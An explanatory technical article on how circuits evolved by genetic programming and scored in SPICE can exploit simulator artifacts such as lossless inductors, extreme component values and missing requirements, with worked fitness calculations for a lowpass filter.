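# Circuit-simulator artifacts in analog circuits evolved by genetic programming

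## How genetic programming designs a circuit and SPICE scores it

Genetic programming is a search method that evolves computer programs. It starts with a random population, scores each program on a task, and builds each new generation mostly from pieces of the better programs. Starting in 1995, the computer scientist John Koza and his colleagues used it to design analog circuits such as filters and amplifiers, in which voltages vary continuously instead of switching between on and off as in digital logic. During the search, a simulation program called SPICE computed how each candidate circuit would behave, and the candidates were ranked on that computed behavior alone, without being built.

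Some of the winning designs matched arrangements that engineers had once patented. Others owed part of their score to unrealistic features of the simulation, such as inductors with no resistance or currents that would burn out a real transistor. A simulator artifact is a feature that raises a circuit's simulated score but would be absent, harmful or impossible in the built circuit. Artifacts arise from what SPICE computes and how the search uses the results.

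*Automated synthesis of analog electrical circuits by means of genetic programming* (Koza, Bennett and colleagues, 1997) applied one procedure to eight design problems. Each problem required both a topology (which components the circuit has and how they connect) and a sizing (the components' numerical values). *The Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, a later chapter by Koza, Bennett and colleagues on the same method, reports that engineers had by then made considerable progress in automating some kinds of digital design, while analog design still depended on experts working largely by hand.

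### Components, netlists and the four analyses

Four kinds of component make up nearly all of the evolved circuits. A resistor opposes current, and the voltage across it is proportional to the current through it. A capacitor stores charge. It blocks steady current and passes alternating current more easily as the frequency rises. An inductor, usually a coil of wire, passes steady current freely and opposes rapid changes in current. A transistor lets a small signal at one terminal control a much larger current between two others, which makes amplification possible.

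SPICE (Simulation Program with Integrated Circuit Emphasis) came out of the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973 and became the standard program for checking a circuit before anyone builds it. Its input is a netlist, a text list of components, connections and values. Here is one for a very crude filter, a single capacitor across the output:

```
One-capacitor filter
VSOURCE 1 0 AC 2
RSOURCE 1 2 1K
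C1      2 0 75N
RLOAD   2 0 1K
.AC DEC 20 1 100K
.END
```

The two numbers after each name are nodes, the points where components meet, and node 0 is ground. VSOURCE supplies an alternating 2 volts, RSOURCE and RLOAD are 1 kilo-ohm resistors, and C1 is a 75-nanofarad capacitor. The .AC line makes SPICE compute the response at 20 frequencies per decade (each tenfold step) from 1 Hz to 100 kHz.

SPICE sets up a system of equations from these lines. Under Kirchhoff's laws, the currents into any node sum to zero, as do the voltages around any loop. Each component adds an equation. A resistor in a netlist obeys Ohm's law exactly, whatever current flows through it, and a transistor follows a mathematical model with a list of parameter values. Transistor equations are nonlinear, so SPICE solves them by repeated approximation. In ngspice, a maintained update of the last Berkeley release, the iteration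 stops once successive node voltages agree to within 0.1% or 1 microvolt, whichever is larger, and the branch currents meet a similar test.

The *Ngspice User's Manual* (Vogt, Atkinson and colleagues, 2026) defines the analyses that ngspice can run on a netlist. Four of them matter for evolved circuits.

The operating point is the set of steady voltages and currents in a circuit whose inputs do not change. To find it, SPICE treats every inductor as a plain wire and every capacitor as a gap. A DC sweep repeats this calculation while one input steps through a range of values. The resulting curve of output against input does not show how long the circuit takes to settle at each point, or whether it settles at all.

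The AC small-signal analysis gives the frequency response. SPICE first finds the operating point, then replaces each nonlinear device with a linear approximation that holds for small changes around that point, and solves the resulting circuit at each frequency. Because this circuit is linear, doubling the input doubles the calculated output, however large the voltages become.

Transient analysis computes how the circuit's voltages and currents change over time. It starts from a DC solution and advances in small time steps, including the time-dependent behavior of capacitors, inductors and sources that the DC solution leaves out. Of the four analyses, its output is closest to what an oscilloscope would show.

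Koza's group chose the SPICE analysis to suit the problem. They used an AC analysis for the filters and a DC sweep over 21 voltages between −250 and +250 millivolts for a circuit meant to output the square root of its input voltage. A circuit that steers a small robot had two inputs, the coordinates of the destination, so they nested one DC sweep inside another, with each voltage running from −4 to +4 volts in steps of 0.2. This covered 1,681 input combinations but gave no information about how the circuit behaves over time.

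### From program tree to circuit

A program in genetic programming is a tree, with one function at the root, its arguments below it, and their arguments below them. A circuit is a network with loops, so Koza's group borrowed an idea from developmental biology and used the program as a set of instructions for growing the circuit.

Growth begins with an embryo, a small fixed circuit. The simplest version has a voltage source, a source resistor, a load resistor, a probe point where SPICE reads the output, and one modifiable wire. The fixed parts never change and ensure that every candidate has an input and an output to measure, so they also serve as a test fixture. Evolution designs everything that grows from the modifiable wires, and the program tree has one main branch for each wire. The embryo for the lowpass filter had two modifiable wires, and the one for the amplifier had three, plus some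 extra fixed components.

Each modifiable wire starts with a writing head, a marker for the place where the next function will act. Some functions insert components. C turns whatever is under the writing head into a capacitor, L into an inductor and R into a resistor. A small arithmetic subtree of additions, subtractions and random constants between −1 and +1 supplies the component's value, which the system reads on a logarithmic scale spanning ten orders of magnitude. Transistor functions come in many variants because a transistor's three terminals can be attached in several ways. One family for a single transistor type has 12 functions.

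Other functions change the topology. SERIES turns the component under the writing head into a chain of that component, a new modifiable wire and a copy of the component. PARALLEL0 puts the copy in parallel with the original, again with new wires. A group of functions connects the circuit to ground or to the power supplies, and a pair called PAIR_CONNECT joins distant parts of the circuit. FLIP reverses a component's polarity. NOOP only delays its branch by a step. Because the system executes the tree level by level, this delay changes the order of growth, which can affect the outcome. END removes the writing head, finishing that part of the circuit.

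Koza and colleagues print an example tree with two main branches. In the right branch, FLIP reverses the second modifiable wire, a no-operation function waits one step, L converts the wire into an inductor whose value derives from the constant −0.657, and END closes the path. The left branch opens with C, which converts the first wire into a capacitor whose value comes from a subtree of three subtractions and four constants. SERIES then splits the capacitor into a chain with three writing heads, and growth continues separately at each. On one of these paths, two L functions occur in a row, so the second overwrites the inductance set by the first. Evolved programs can carry this sort of redundancy without lowering their score, since the score depends only on the finished circuit.

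When every function has run, the system writes out the finished circuit as a netlist and passes it to SPICE. Koza's group had to modify the 217,000-line simulator considerably to run it inside their own program. A formula called the fitness measure converts the voltages SPICE computes into a single number, and in this work lower numbers are better. A circuit that SPICE cannot simulate receives a very large penalty value instead.

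Programs with low fitness values are then more likely to become parents. Crossover swaps a subtree from one parent with a subtree from the other, and mutation changes a tree at random. A typing rule allows subtrees that compute component values to be exchanged only with each other, and the same applies to subtrees that continue the construction. Every child is therefore a program that runs and produces a circuit, though SPICE may be unable to simulate it. In some problems, evolution could also create subprograms that the main branches call more than once, which lets a useful piece of circuitry appear in several places.

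The population was divided among 64 processors, with 10,000 programs on each. Every generation, each processor sent 2% of its programs, chosen by fitness, to each of its four neighbors. This migration spread good programs across the processors, while keeping the groups otherwise separate preserved some variety.

### The lowpass filter's score, worked through

A lowpass filter lets slow oscillations through and suppresses fast ones. In the 1997 problem, it had to pass everything below 1,000 Hz and stop everything above 2,000 Hz, using only inductors and capacitors. The source had an amplitude of 2 volts, and the source and load resistors were each 1 kilo-ohm.

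These values explain why the target in the passband (the frequencies to let through) is 1 volt. With a plain wire between the resistors, the two equal resistances divide the 2 volts in half. No arrangement of inductors and capacitors can raise this voltage, because a 2-volt source behind 1 kilo-ohm can deliver at most half a milliwatt, which corresponds to an amplitude of 1 volt across a 1 kilo-ohm load. In the stopband (the frequencies to suppress), the target is 0 volts.

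SPICE reports the output voltage at 101 frequencies from 1 Hz to 100,000 Hz, 20 per decade, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The fitness is

$$F=\sum_{i=0}^{100} W\big(d(f_i),f_i\big)\,d(f_i)$$

where $f_i$ is the frequency at point $i$, $d(f_i)$ is the absolute difference in volts between the output and the target there, and $W$ is a weight. The weight is 1 if the deviation is acceptable and 10 if it is not.

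| Frequency range | Points | Target | Weight 1 | Weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 Hz | 61 | 1 V | 970 mV to 1 V | below 970 mV |
| between 1,000 and 2,000 Hz | 5 | none | ignored | ignored |
| 2,000 to 100,000 Hz | 35 | 0 V | up to 1 mV | above 1 mV |

These limits are demanding because the output must fall to one millivolt, a thousandth of the passband level, within a single doubling of frequency. That is a drop of 60 decibels (a voltage ratio in decibels is 20 times its base-10 logarithm). An engineer would meet the requirement with a fifth-order elliptic filter, a design that Wilhelm Cauer invented and patented. Koza and colleagues specify one with a reflection coefficient of 24.3%, which means that the filter reflects at most 24.3% of the signal voltage back towards the source within the passband. The 970-millivolt limit follows from this, since $\sqrt{1-0.243^2}\approx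 0.970$.

Some simple cases show how the formula ranks circuits.

| Circuit | Passband part | Stopband part | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No output at any frequency | 61 × 1 × 10 = 610 | 0 | 610 |
| Plain wire, 1 V at every frequency | 0 | 35 × 1 × 10 = 350 | 350 |
| One 75 nF capacitor across the load | 0.13 | 131.3 | about 131 |
| Exactly at the limit at every scored point | 61 × 0.03 = 1.83 | 35 × 0.001 = 0.035 | 1.865 |

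The one-capacitor filter is the netlist printed earlier. Its output stays above 970 millivolts up to 1,000 Hz, but it still passes about 905 millivolts near 2,000 Hz and some 42 millivolts at 100,000 Hz, where the limit is 1 millivolt. It is useless as a lowpass filter, but it scores far better than a wire. Because partial improvements raise the score, crossover can build on them, and the search makes progress without any knowledge of filters.

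Koza's group also counted hits, the number of points that have an acceptable voltage or lie in the ignored band. The wire and the capacitor both have 66 hits out of 101, so hits alone do not distinguish them. A filter with one small violation can rank ahead of a fully compliant filter on fitness, despite having fewer hits. For example, an output of 2 millivolts at one stopband frequency violates the specification but adds only 0.02 to the fitness, while an acceptable 970 millivolts at one passband frequency adds 0.03.

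In one run described in the later chapter, a circuit from generation 32 reached a fitness of 0.00781 with all 101 hits, an average deviation of about 81 microvolts over the 96 scored points. The circuit was a seven-rung ladder, with inductors in a row along the top and capacitors leading down to ground, which is the standard textbook form of a Butterworth or Chebyshev filter. Other runs produced Cauer's elliptic topology and another known arrangement, the "bridged T".

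Koza and colleagues stress that they put no filter theory into the system, including Kirchhoff's laws, Laplace transforms and the other usual mathematics of filter design. That is fair for the search procedure, though people chose the embryo and decided that a filter should consist of inductors and capacitors. Kirchhoff's laws did enter through SPICE. The search's only information about electricity came from SPICE, as one number per circuit. For the lowpass filter, this number is a sum based on the voltage at a single node, and it does not include the component count, the component values or the currents through the components.

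### The scale of the 1997 experiments

The lowpass filter was the first of the eight problems. The others were a crossover filter, which splits an audio signal between a woofer and a tweeter; a source identification circuit, which responds differently to signals of different frequencies; an amplifier, scored on its output at a few steady input voltages; a computational circuit, whose output is a mathematical function of its input; a time-optimal controller; a temperature-sensing circuit; and a voltage reference circuit, which should hold its output constant when conditions change. Koza, Bennett and colleagues (1997) say they supplied minimal information for each problem, chiefly the number of inputs and outputs, the available component types, and the fitness measure. For every problem, they obtained a design that was satisfactory by that problem's fitness measure on the first or second run.

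This list is easy to confuse with the one in a later paper, *Synthesis of topology and sizing of analog electrical circuits* (Koza, Bennett and colleagues, 2000). That paper also covers eight circuits, but it has a highpass filter, a bandstop filter and a frequency-measuring circuit instead of the crossover filter, temperature sensor and voltage reference.

The population in 1997 was 640,000 circuits. An average result took about 38.6 million evaluations, or about 60 generations, and about two days on the 64 processors. That is a little under 0.3 seconds of processor time per circuit on 80 MHz chips.

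Physical testing could not have kept that pace. If a technician working nonstop needed ten minutes to assemble and measure each circuit, 38.6 million circuits would take more than 700 years. Soldered circuits are also awkward to alter. Vogt and colleagues give this as a general reason to simulate, since changing a component's value takes a moment in a netlist but is often difficult or impossible in hardware. Evolution does little except change components and connections, and most of the results in the early generations are worthless. SPICE could not simulate a large majority of the random circuits in generation 0, and even the better ones among the rest were far from a working design. Building them would only have produced a score, which the simulator could supply in a fraction of a second.

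## What counts as a simulator artifact

A circuit feature counts as a simulator artifact if it improves the simulated score and, when the circuit is built, either the improvement disappears or the circuit shows a failing that the score didn't measure.

A sound circuit that SPICE cannot solve does not meet the first condition, because the penalty for unsolvable circuits makes its score worse rather than better. The search still loses a good design.

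A plain wire offered as an amplifier is not a simulator artifact, because a real wire behaves exactly as SPICE predicts and its lack of gain is plain in the simulated results. The problem is the weights used in scoring. Koza, Jones and colleagues, in *Toward Automated Design of Industrial-Strength Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, point out that a wire scores very well if gain, output offset and distortion carry equal weight, because it adds no offset or distortion. Almost any single change to the wire makes the score worse, so the search can get stuck there.

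### Four causes

| Cause | What goes wrong | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete model | The equations for a component leave out something that the real part does | Simulation: the component model |
| Unobtainable part | The search may choose a part or value that nobody can buy or make | Specification: the allowed parts |
| Numerical failure | SPICE returns voltages that do not solve the circuit's equations, or that depend on the program's settings | Simulation: the solver |
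| Missing requirement | SPICE is right, but the fitness measure omits a property that the circuit needs | Specification: the fitness measure |

Incomplete models and numerical failures make the computed voltages differ from those in the built circuit. When a circuit uses unobtainable parts or its requirements are incomplete, the computed voltages are correct, but the circuit cannot be built or has been simulated under only some of the conditions in which it must work. A more accurate simulator would not fix either of these two problems.

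Strictly speaking, only a numerical failure is a fault in SPICE. The program solves whatever equations the netlist defines. An inductor line represents an ideal inductor, and a user can model the winding's resistance by adding a resistor in series. Koza's L function inserted only the inductor, so leaving out the resistance was a modeling choice, though it makes the simulation wrong.

An ideal part is not an artifact merely because it is ideal. Koza and colleagues describe the circuit of the LM124, a commercial amplifier with a gain of 100 decibels (a factor of 100,000), as 13 transistors, two resistors, one capacitor and four current sources. In a netlist, a current source delivers a fixed current whatever the voltage across it, which no real device can do. Engineers use the symbol as shorthand for a few transistors that approximate this behavior closely enough over the voltages the circuit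 uses, and the LM124 works. An evolved circuit that worked only if its current source still delivered that current at 1,000 volts would rely on an artifact.

### Constructed cases

The lowpass filter's inductors are a simple example of an incomplete model, because the simulation leaves out their winding resistance. The test fixture has a 2-volt source and two 1 kilo-ohm resistors. At the lowest frequencies, ideal inductors in series between source and load act as a plain wire, and the output is 1 volt. If the real windings have a total resistance of 100 ohms, the output is 2 × 1,000 / 2,100, or about 0.952 volts. This is below the 970-millivolt limit, so a filter that meets the specification with ideal inductors fails it with this resistance. Each such frequency adds about 0.48 to the fitness, which is some 60 times the entire fitness of the filter from generation 32 (0.00781).

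A 1-microfarad capacitor in a circuit meant for a chip is an example of an unobtainable part. SPICE computes its effect correctly, but at a typical density of one femtofarad (a billionth of a microfarad) per square micrometer, it would cover about ten square centimeters of silicon, which is more than the area of an ordinary chip. On a circuit board, the same capacitor is a cheap standard part. Whether a value counts as an artifact therefore depends on how the circuit is meant to be built.

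Koza and colleagues say that practical work needs resistor and capacitor values within about three orders of magnitude, but their earlier searches typically covered ten. If a search drew ten component values evenly on a logarithmic scale over the full range, all ten would fall within the practical three orders of magnitude only about six times in a million. Evolution does not draw values evenly, but the figure gives an idea of how much of the permitted space is impractical.

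A filter might call for a capacitor of 203.7 nanofarads. Shops don't stock that value, but standard capacitors of 180 and 22 nanofarads in parallel make 202, which is within 1%. If the filter still meets its specification with 202 nanofarads, and with the few percent by which real capacitors vary, the value is unusual but not an artifact. An engineer may dislike odd topologies and redundant components, but they are not artifacts either if the built circuit does what the simulated one did.

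Numerical failure is harder to spot, because the output looks like any other. Under ngspice's default tolerance, the iteration can stop when two successive estimates of a 10-volt node differ by just under 10 millivolts. The remaining error is usually far smaller, since the method converges quickly near a solution. But if it converges slowly, the circuit's reported error of 1 millivolt may depend on where the iteration stopped. Rerunning the netlist with a tighter tolerance is a direct check. If the score changes, it depends partly on the solver, since a real circuit has no tolerance setting.

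A circuit can fail because a requirement was missing, even if the simulation had no errors. Suppose an amplifier has exactly the right gain at 27°C, the temperature at which SPICE simulated it, because two effects happen to cancel there. At −40°C they no longer cancel and the gain collapses. SPICE could have computed this too, but nobody ran it at that temperature. Koza and colleagues call the extreme conditions that a commercial circuit has to withstand "corners". Their examples include temperatures from −40 to +105°C, a supply at 90% or 110% of its nominal voltage, and a component at 75% or 125% of its nominal value.

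Testing both extremes of a condition doubles the number of simulations, so checking every corner of the three conditions multiplies it by eight. An average result in the 1997 experiments took about two days and would have taken about 16 with these checks.

Some artifacts have two causes. Suppose a small transistor, rated for 200 milliamperes, is connected so that it carries 5 amperes with 15 volts across it, and SPICE computes the current correctly. A real transistor would dissipate 75 watts and burn out almost immediately. The simulated one keeps working because the simulation's equations contain no temperature at which it is destroyed, and the circuit keeps its good score because the fitness measure does not include current.

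Either repair would be enough. A penalty on current would lead the search to discard the circuit, even with the same transistor model. If the model instead made overloaded transistors stop conducting, the output would fail and the existing fitness measure would capture the failure. The artifact therefore comes from both an incomplete model and a missing requirement. The penalty is much easier to add, since SPICE already calculates the current.

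### The "clean hands" argument

Koza and colleagues say that none of their earlier runs culled "egregiously flawed" circuits, such as those that drew enormous amounts of current or had no connection to the incoming signal, the output or the power supplies. They deliberately left out even elementary electronics, such as a limit on current, because they were trying to use as little human knowledge of circuits as possible, an approach they call "clean hands".

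The group did give its system some help. *Toward Industrial-Strength Automated Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming* (Koza, Jones and colleagues, 2004), the slides for a conference talk on the same project, mentions that the earlier system already dealt with isolated subcircuits and dangling components. But the group withheld much of the help it could have given. In re-creating six circuits patented after 2000, it used the same techniques for every problem and did not allow reusable subprograms, even where a circuit had obvious repetition.

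The argument for working this way starts from the aim of the research, to find out what evolution can produce from only a statement of the desired behavior. *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) adopts the computer scientist Arthur Samuel's aim for machine intelligence, which is to get computers to do what needs to be done without telling them exactly how. In the talk, Koza and colleagues say clean-hands work is designed to show that evolution "CAN solve" a type of problem.

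In *On the Theory of Designing Circuits using Genetic Programming* (1998), Andre, Bennett and colleagues had already explored a way to do without a hand-chosen embryo, because they regarded even that as problem-specific knowledge.

The next premise is that added knowledge would make it unclear who deserves credit for the design. Koza's group don't state this, but the phrase "clean hands" makes little sense without it. If a run starts with a working amplifier stage, it is hard to tell how much of the final amplifier came from the search and how much from the engineer who supplied the stage.

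Credit mattered because the group claimed that its results were "human-competitive". Koza gives eight criteria for that label, and a result needs to meet only one. For example, it could match or improve on a past patent, or merit publication even if readers ignored that a machine had produced it. He counts at least 76 such results, including amplifiers with gains of 60 and 96 decibels. None of the criteria requires anyone to have built the result. The tutorial *Introduction to Genetic Programming* (Koza, 2004) lists the role of an explicit knowledge base in the method as "None".

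These two premises justify leaving out physical limits only if specifying such limits makes it unclear whether the person or the system deserves credit for the design, and this is the weak point of the argument. The user always has to tell the system what the circuit should do. Koza says the user must determine the fitness measure before a run, and Koza and Bennett, in *Automatic design of analog electrical circuits using genetic programming*, describe it as the desired behavior restated as a measurable quantity. Supply current is also measurable. "Draw less than 5 milliamperes" gives the search no more information about how to design an amplifier than "amplify by a factor of 1,000" does, whereas a ready-made input stage supplies part of the design.

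Koza and colleagues treat current both as general knowledge about circuits and as part of the problem. They list the culling of circuits with excessive current under general knowledge, next to ready-made building blocks such as current mirrors (pairs of transistors that copy a current). Later in the same chapter, they include supply current in a new fitness measure with 16 elements, most of which they took from the data sheets of commercial amplifiers. A figure on a data sheet is part of the problem, so including it from the start would not have reduced the credit due to the search.

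### Whether leaving out limits made the problem easier

A more damaging objection is that a problem may be easier without physical limits. Adding a limit can reduce the number of acceptable circuits but never increase it. For amplifiers, the limits also conflict with the main goal of high gain. Koza and colleagues note that output offset, supply current and input bias current all become harder to keep within bounds as the gain rises. Without those limits, the search can raise the gain while avoiding much of what makes high gain difficult.

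All 11 of Koza and colleagues' full runs on the six patented circuits gave a satisfactory solution, which they take as a sign that the method was nowhere near its limits. It could also mean that the requirements were too lenient. They report that published fitness measures for evolved circuits rarely had as many as four elements, while commercial data sheets typically specify a dozen or more.

The runs with 16 elements partly support this reading. The target was an amplifier with a gain of 40 decibels, a factor of 100, and a fixed input stage helped the search. The best circuit of one run met every requirement except supply current, which was 30 milliamperes. In a second run, the group changed how supply current counted towards the score, and the best circuit had an input bias current of 112 nanoamperes, above the limit of 80. The two requirements that the search failed to meet were therefore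 ones that a simpler fitness measure would have ignored. But two runs from an unfinished project are weak evidence, and they cannot separate the effect of physical limits from the general difficulty of balancing 16 goals.

A stricter specification is harder to satisfy, but it does not always lengthen the search, because limits can also make the search more efficient. Koza and colleagues expected that removing circuits with missing connections would reduce computing time and leave more useful variety in the population. A narrower range of component values also leaves fewer combinations to try.

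The objection also leaves part of the original claim intact. The search found Cauer's filter topology guided only by a weighted sum of voltage errors, and that is a real result about search even if one objects to the lossless inductors. It does not show that the search could have solved an engineer's problem, which involves real parts and a power budget.

Koza and colleagues conceded much of this. They call the clean-hands orientation "entirely irrelevant to a practicing engineer" who wants to design real-world circuits, and they had begun to cull circuits that drew excessive current. The concession weakens the claim that the evolved circuits are human-competitive, because many of the patents used for comparison came from practicing engineers who were designing for real components.

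## Filters with extreme component values and lossless parts

The evolved lowpass filters depended on the search being able to give components almost any value and on inductors having no resistance, neither of which is possible with real parts. The wide range of values did less harm than one might expect. The missing resistance matters more because it can change which filter gets the best score.

### From subtree to component value

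Koza's group set component values while the circuit grew. Their patent on the system, *Method and apparatus for automated design of complex structures using genetic programming* (Koza, Bennett and Andre, 1999), claims a step that creates a component's value "without use of an initially provided value". Conventional optimizers instead adjust the values in a circuit whose structure is already chosen. The arithmetic subtree that supplies the value can be quite small. In an example from *Developmental Genetic Programming*, a subtree of seven points (functions and constants) sets the value of a capacitor that has just replaced an inductor.

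A subtree returns a plain number, which the system has to turn into ohms, farads or henries. On a logarithmic scale the number acts as an exponent. In its simplest form, a mapping over ten orders of magnitude is

$$v = v_0 \cdot 10^{u}, \qquad -5 \le u \le 5$$

where $u$ is the subtree's result and $v_0$ is a central value for that kind of component. Adding 0.3 to $u$ doubles the component, and adding 1 multiplies it by ten. A constant of −0.657, like the one in the example tree described earlier, would give 0.22 times the central value. A small mutation therefore changes a tiny capacitor and a huge one by the same percentage. On a linear scale from 0.01 ohms to 100 megohms, half of all random resistors would exceed 50 megohms, and the search would almost never try 1 kilo-ohm.

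Random subtrees tend to produce values near the middle of the ten decades. A seven-point tree of two-argument functions contains four constants. If the functions only add and subtract, and each constant is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and +1, the result can range from −4 to +4. About 80% of results, however, lie between −1.5 and +1.5, the middle three decades. If a circuit has ten components sized this way, the chance that all ten fall within those three decades is about one in ten, compared with six in a million for values drawn evenly over all ten decades. Reaching the ends of the range takes a larger subtree or several constants that shift the result in the same direction.

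An extreme component value is a problem only when the circuit's behavior depends on it, and many such values have no effect. A 0.01-ohm resistor in series with a 1-kilo-ohm load acts as a wire, and a 100-megohm resistor across the same load acts as an open circuit. An engineer can replace such a part with a wire or an open circuit and run the simulation again. If the score stays the same, the builder does not need a part with that value.

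The functions that change the topology also affect the sizing. In their patent, Koza and colleagues apply SERIES to a 5-ohm resistor and get two 5-ohm resistors with a combined resistance of 10 ohms. PARALLEL gives a pair with a combined resistance of 2.5 ohms. For capacitors the effects are reversed. They later considered a different rule, under which the two new parts together would behave like the original, so a step could change the topology without affecting the sizing. Each resistor in a series pair, for example, would get half the original resistance. The older rule has the practical advantage of producing runs of identical parts, which are convenient to buy.

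### Ten decades against three

The central value determines which ten decades the search covers. If it is 1 kilo-ohm for resistors, 1 nanofarad for capacitors and 1 millihenry for inductors, the ends of each range are as follows.

| Component | Smallest | What that amounts to | Largest | What that amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistor | 0.01 Ω | about 5 mm of narrow copper track on a circuit board | 100 MΩ | a specialist part, easily upset by leakage across a dirty board |
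| Capacitor | 10 fF | far less than the stray capacitance between neighboring tracks | 100 µF | a common electrolytic capacitor |
| Inductor | 10 nH | about 1 cm of wire | 100 H | an iron-cored coil, usually with thousands of ohms in its winding |

The smallest component values are hard to build because the wiring between parts contributes as much as the parts themselves. A netlist treats every connection as perfect, so a simulated circuit can depend on a 10-femtofarad capacitor even though the stray capacitance on a real board is a hundred times larger.

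Koza and colleagues put the practical range of component values at about three orders of magnitude in a discussion of chip area. A smaller chip costs less because more copies fit on a silicon wafer and a single flaw ruins a smaller share of them. On a chip, a resistor is often a folded chain of patches of resistive material, and a capacitor is often a pair of conductive areas, so larger values need more area. At one femtofarad per square micrometer, a 10-femtofarad capacitor occupies 10 square micrometers. A 10-picofarad capacitor, with a thousand times that capacitance, needs a square 100 micrometers on a side, and a 1-nanofarad capacitor needs a square millimeter.

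On a circuit board the limits are much wider. Suppliers stock resistors from about 1 ohm to 10 megohms, a range of seven decades, and capacitors over an even wider range. The gap between ten decades and three is a serious objection to an evolved integrated circuit, but for a filter on a board, only the outermost values are hard to obtain. The inductors are the parts of a board filter most likely to cause trouble.

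### The sizes that the lowpass problem demands

The problem statement largely determines how big a lowpass filter's inductors are, whoever designs it. In one of the oldest ladder designs, all the sections are identical. Between two equal resistances $R$, with a cutoff frequency $f_c$, each full coil and each full capacitor has the value

$$L=\frac{R}{\pi f_c}, \qquad C=\frac{1}{\pi f_c R}$$

With the 1 kilo-ohm resistors of the 1997 fixture and a cutoff of 1,500 Hz, midway between the two band edges, the formulas give 212 millihenries and 212 nanofarads. A seven-section ladder with these values has seven coils in series, a 212-nanofarad capacitor to ground at each of the six inner junctions, and a 106-nanofarad capacitor to ground at each end.

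With ideal parts, this ladder meets the 1997 specification. Its lowest output at any scored passband frequency is 978 millivolts, at 1,000 Hz. At 2,000 Hz the output is about 0.03 millivolts, well below the 1-millivolt limit. Its fitness is about 0.05, compared with a better (lower) 0.00781 for the evolved ladder from generation 32, but both belong to the same family and need parts that meet the same demands.

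Those component values are practical on a circuit board but not feasible on a chip. Any electronics supplier sells capacitors close to 212 nanofarads. Inductors of around 200 millihenries are also available, though they are bulky compared with the other parts, and an engineer might have them wound to order. On silicon, the capacitors alone would take up about 15 square centimeters. A chip's flat spiral inductors typically reach some tens of nanohenries, which is millions of times less than the filter needs.

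The same equations show that the required values fall as the frequency rises. The evolved lowpass filter in *Automatic Synthesis of Parameterized Topologies by Means of Genetic Programming* makes this relationship explicit. The evolved program takes the passband boundary F1 as an input and produces a filter with four capacitors and five inductors. Each of the nine values is an expression containing F1. The first inductor, for example, is 113/F1.

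If that expression gives henries, which would suit a filter between 1 kilo-ohm resistances, the coil is 5.65 henries for a boundary of 20 Hz (the bottom of human hearing), 113 millihenries for 1,000 Hz and 1.13 millihenries for 100,000 Hz. With ideal parts, dividing every inductance and capacitance by the same factor moves the response up in frequency without changing its shape, so the formula remains valid in simulation at any boundary. In practice, it is useful only where somebody can wind the coil, and a boundary of 0.1 Hz would require 1,130 henries.

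### Preferred values

Manufacturers sell resistors, capacitors and small inductors in standard series of preferred values, which repeat in every decade. The E12 series has twelve: 10, 12, 15, 18, 22, 27, 33, 39, 47, 56, 68 and 82. Each is about 21% larger than the one before, so the nearest standard part is within about 10% of any value a designer wants. The E24 series has twice as many values, which halves the worst error to about 5%.

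How much rounding harms a filter depends on whether the errors are in the same direction. If every coil and capacitor is 5% too large, the response keeps its shape and moves down in frequency by about 5%. If the coils are too large and the capacitors too small by the same proportion, the cutoff hardly moves, but the filter no longer matches the source and load resistances, and some of the signal reflects to the source.

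A small change in component values is enough to make the ladder with 212-millihenry coils fail. The nearest values in the E24 series are 220 millihenries, 220 nanofarads and, for the end capacitors, 110 nanofarads, which makes every component 3.7% too large. The cutoff falls from 1,500 to 1,447 Hz, and the output at 1,000 Hz drops from 978 to 954 millivolts, below the 970-millivolt limit. This adds about 0.5 to the fitness and leaves 100 hits out of 101.

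Rounding in the other direction works. With 200 millihenries, 200 nanofarads and 100 nanofarads, also in the E24 series, the cutoff rises to 1,592 Hz. The output stays above 985 millivolts at all 61 passband points and reaches only about 0.11 millivolts at 2,000 Hz. The fitness is about 0.03, slightly better than before rounding. Since the next nearest standard parts can pass when the nearest ones fail, it makes sense to choose among standard values during the search, using the simulated response to compare them.

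Khalifa and Horrocks (2000), in *Analog Circuits Design Automation Tool Using Genetic Algorithms*, did this for filters whose topology could also change. They used a genetic algorithm, which evolves strings of bits instead of program trees. Each gene describes one component in four fields: its type, a pointer into a list of permitted values, and the two nodes it connects. The Null type inserts no component, so the search can produce a cheaper circuit with fewer parts.

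The program calculates the frequency response directly from the circuit's equations, without SPICE. It compares the response with a template of upper and lower limits, weighting squared errors in the passband twice as heavily as those in the stopband. Every component value comes from a fixed list, so a good result can't be made worse by rounding the values afterwards.

Khalifa and Horrocks set three lowpass templates, which allowed ripple (variation within the passband) of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 decibels and required attenuation of 100, 60 and 50 decibels respectively. Each template yielded five or six solutions on average. Khalifa and Horrocks print the component values of two of the lowpass circuits, and all the values are in the E12 series.

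| Component | Values in the two printed lowpass filters |
|---|---|
| Resistors | 5.6, 68, 100 and 470 Ω |
| Inductors | 0.22 and 1.0 mH |
| Capacitors | 10, 18, 22, 82, 100, 150 and 180 nF |

The values of each kind of component in the table span at most a factor of 100. An electronics hobbyist could buy all of the parts. A 1-millihenry coil is far smaller than a 200-millihenry one.

The comparison with Koza's filters is limited because Khalifa and Horrocks used an easier specification. They placed the stopband edge at ten times the frequency of the passband edge, while Koza's lowpass problem allowed a factor of only two. The output of a simple filter with one coil and two capacitors eventually falls by 60 decibels for each tenfold rise in frequency. A filter needs more components, or a more delicate arrangement of them, to achieve the same drop within a doubling of frequency. The experiment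 shows that evolution can work with standard component values, but not how well the same approach would do on Koza's 1997 specification.

A preferred value also does not guarantee a sensible component. One of the highpass filters printed by Khalifa and Horrocks has a 0.15-ohm resistor and a 4.7-millihenry coil. An ordinary coil of that size has several ohms of winding resistance. The four fields of a gene do not include winding resistance, so replacing the resistor with a plain wire would change the calculated result, even though the coil in a built filter would add far more resistance than the resistor.

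### What winding resistance does to the score

In the earlier example, 100 ohms of winding resistance put the lowpass filter outside its specification. For any total winding resistance of $R_w$ ohms between source and load, the low-frequency output is

$$V_{out}=\frac{2\times 1000}{2000+R_w}\ \text{volts}$$

This falls below the 970-millivolt limit once $R_w$ exceeds about 62 ohms. Seven coils could have at most 8.8 ohms each.

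Engineers describe the loss in a coil by its quality factor, or Q, which is the coil's reactance (its opposition to alternating current) divided by its resistance. At 1,000 Hz, the reactance of a 212-millihenry coil is 1,333 ohms. A resistance of 50 ohms gives a Q of about 27, which is modest but believable for a compact coil at audio frequencies. Keeping the resistance within a limit of 8.8 ohms requires a Q of at least about 150, and therefore thick wire on a large, good core.

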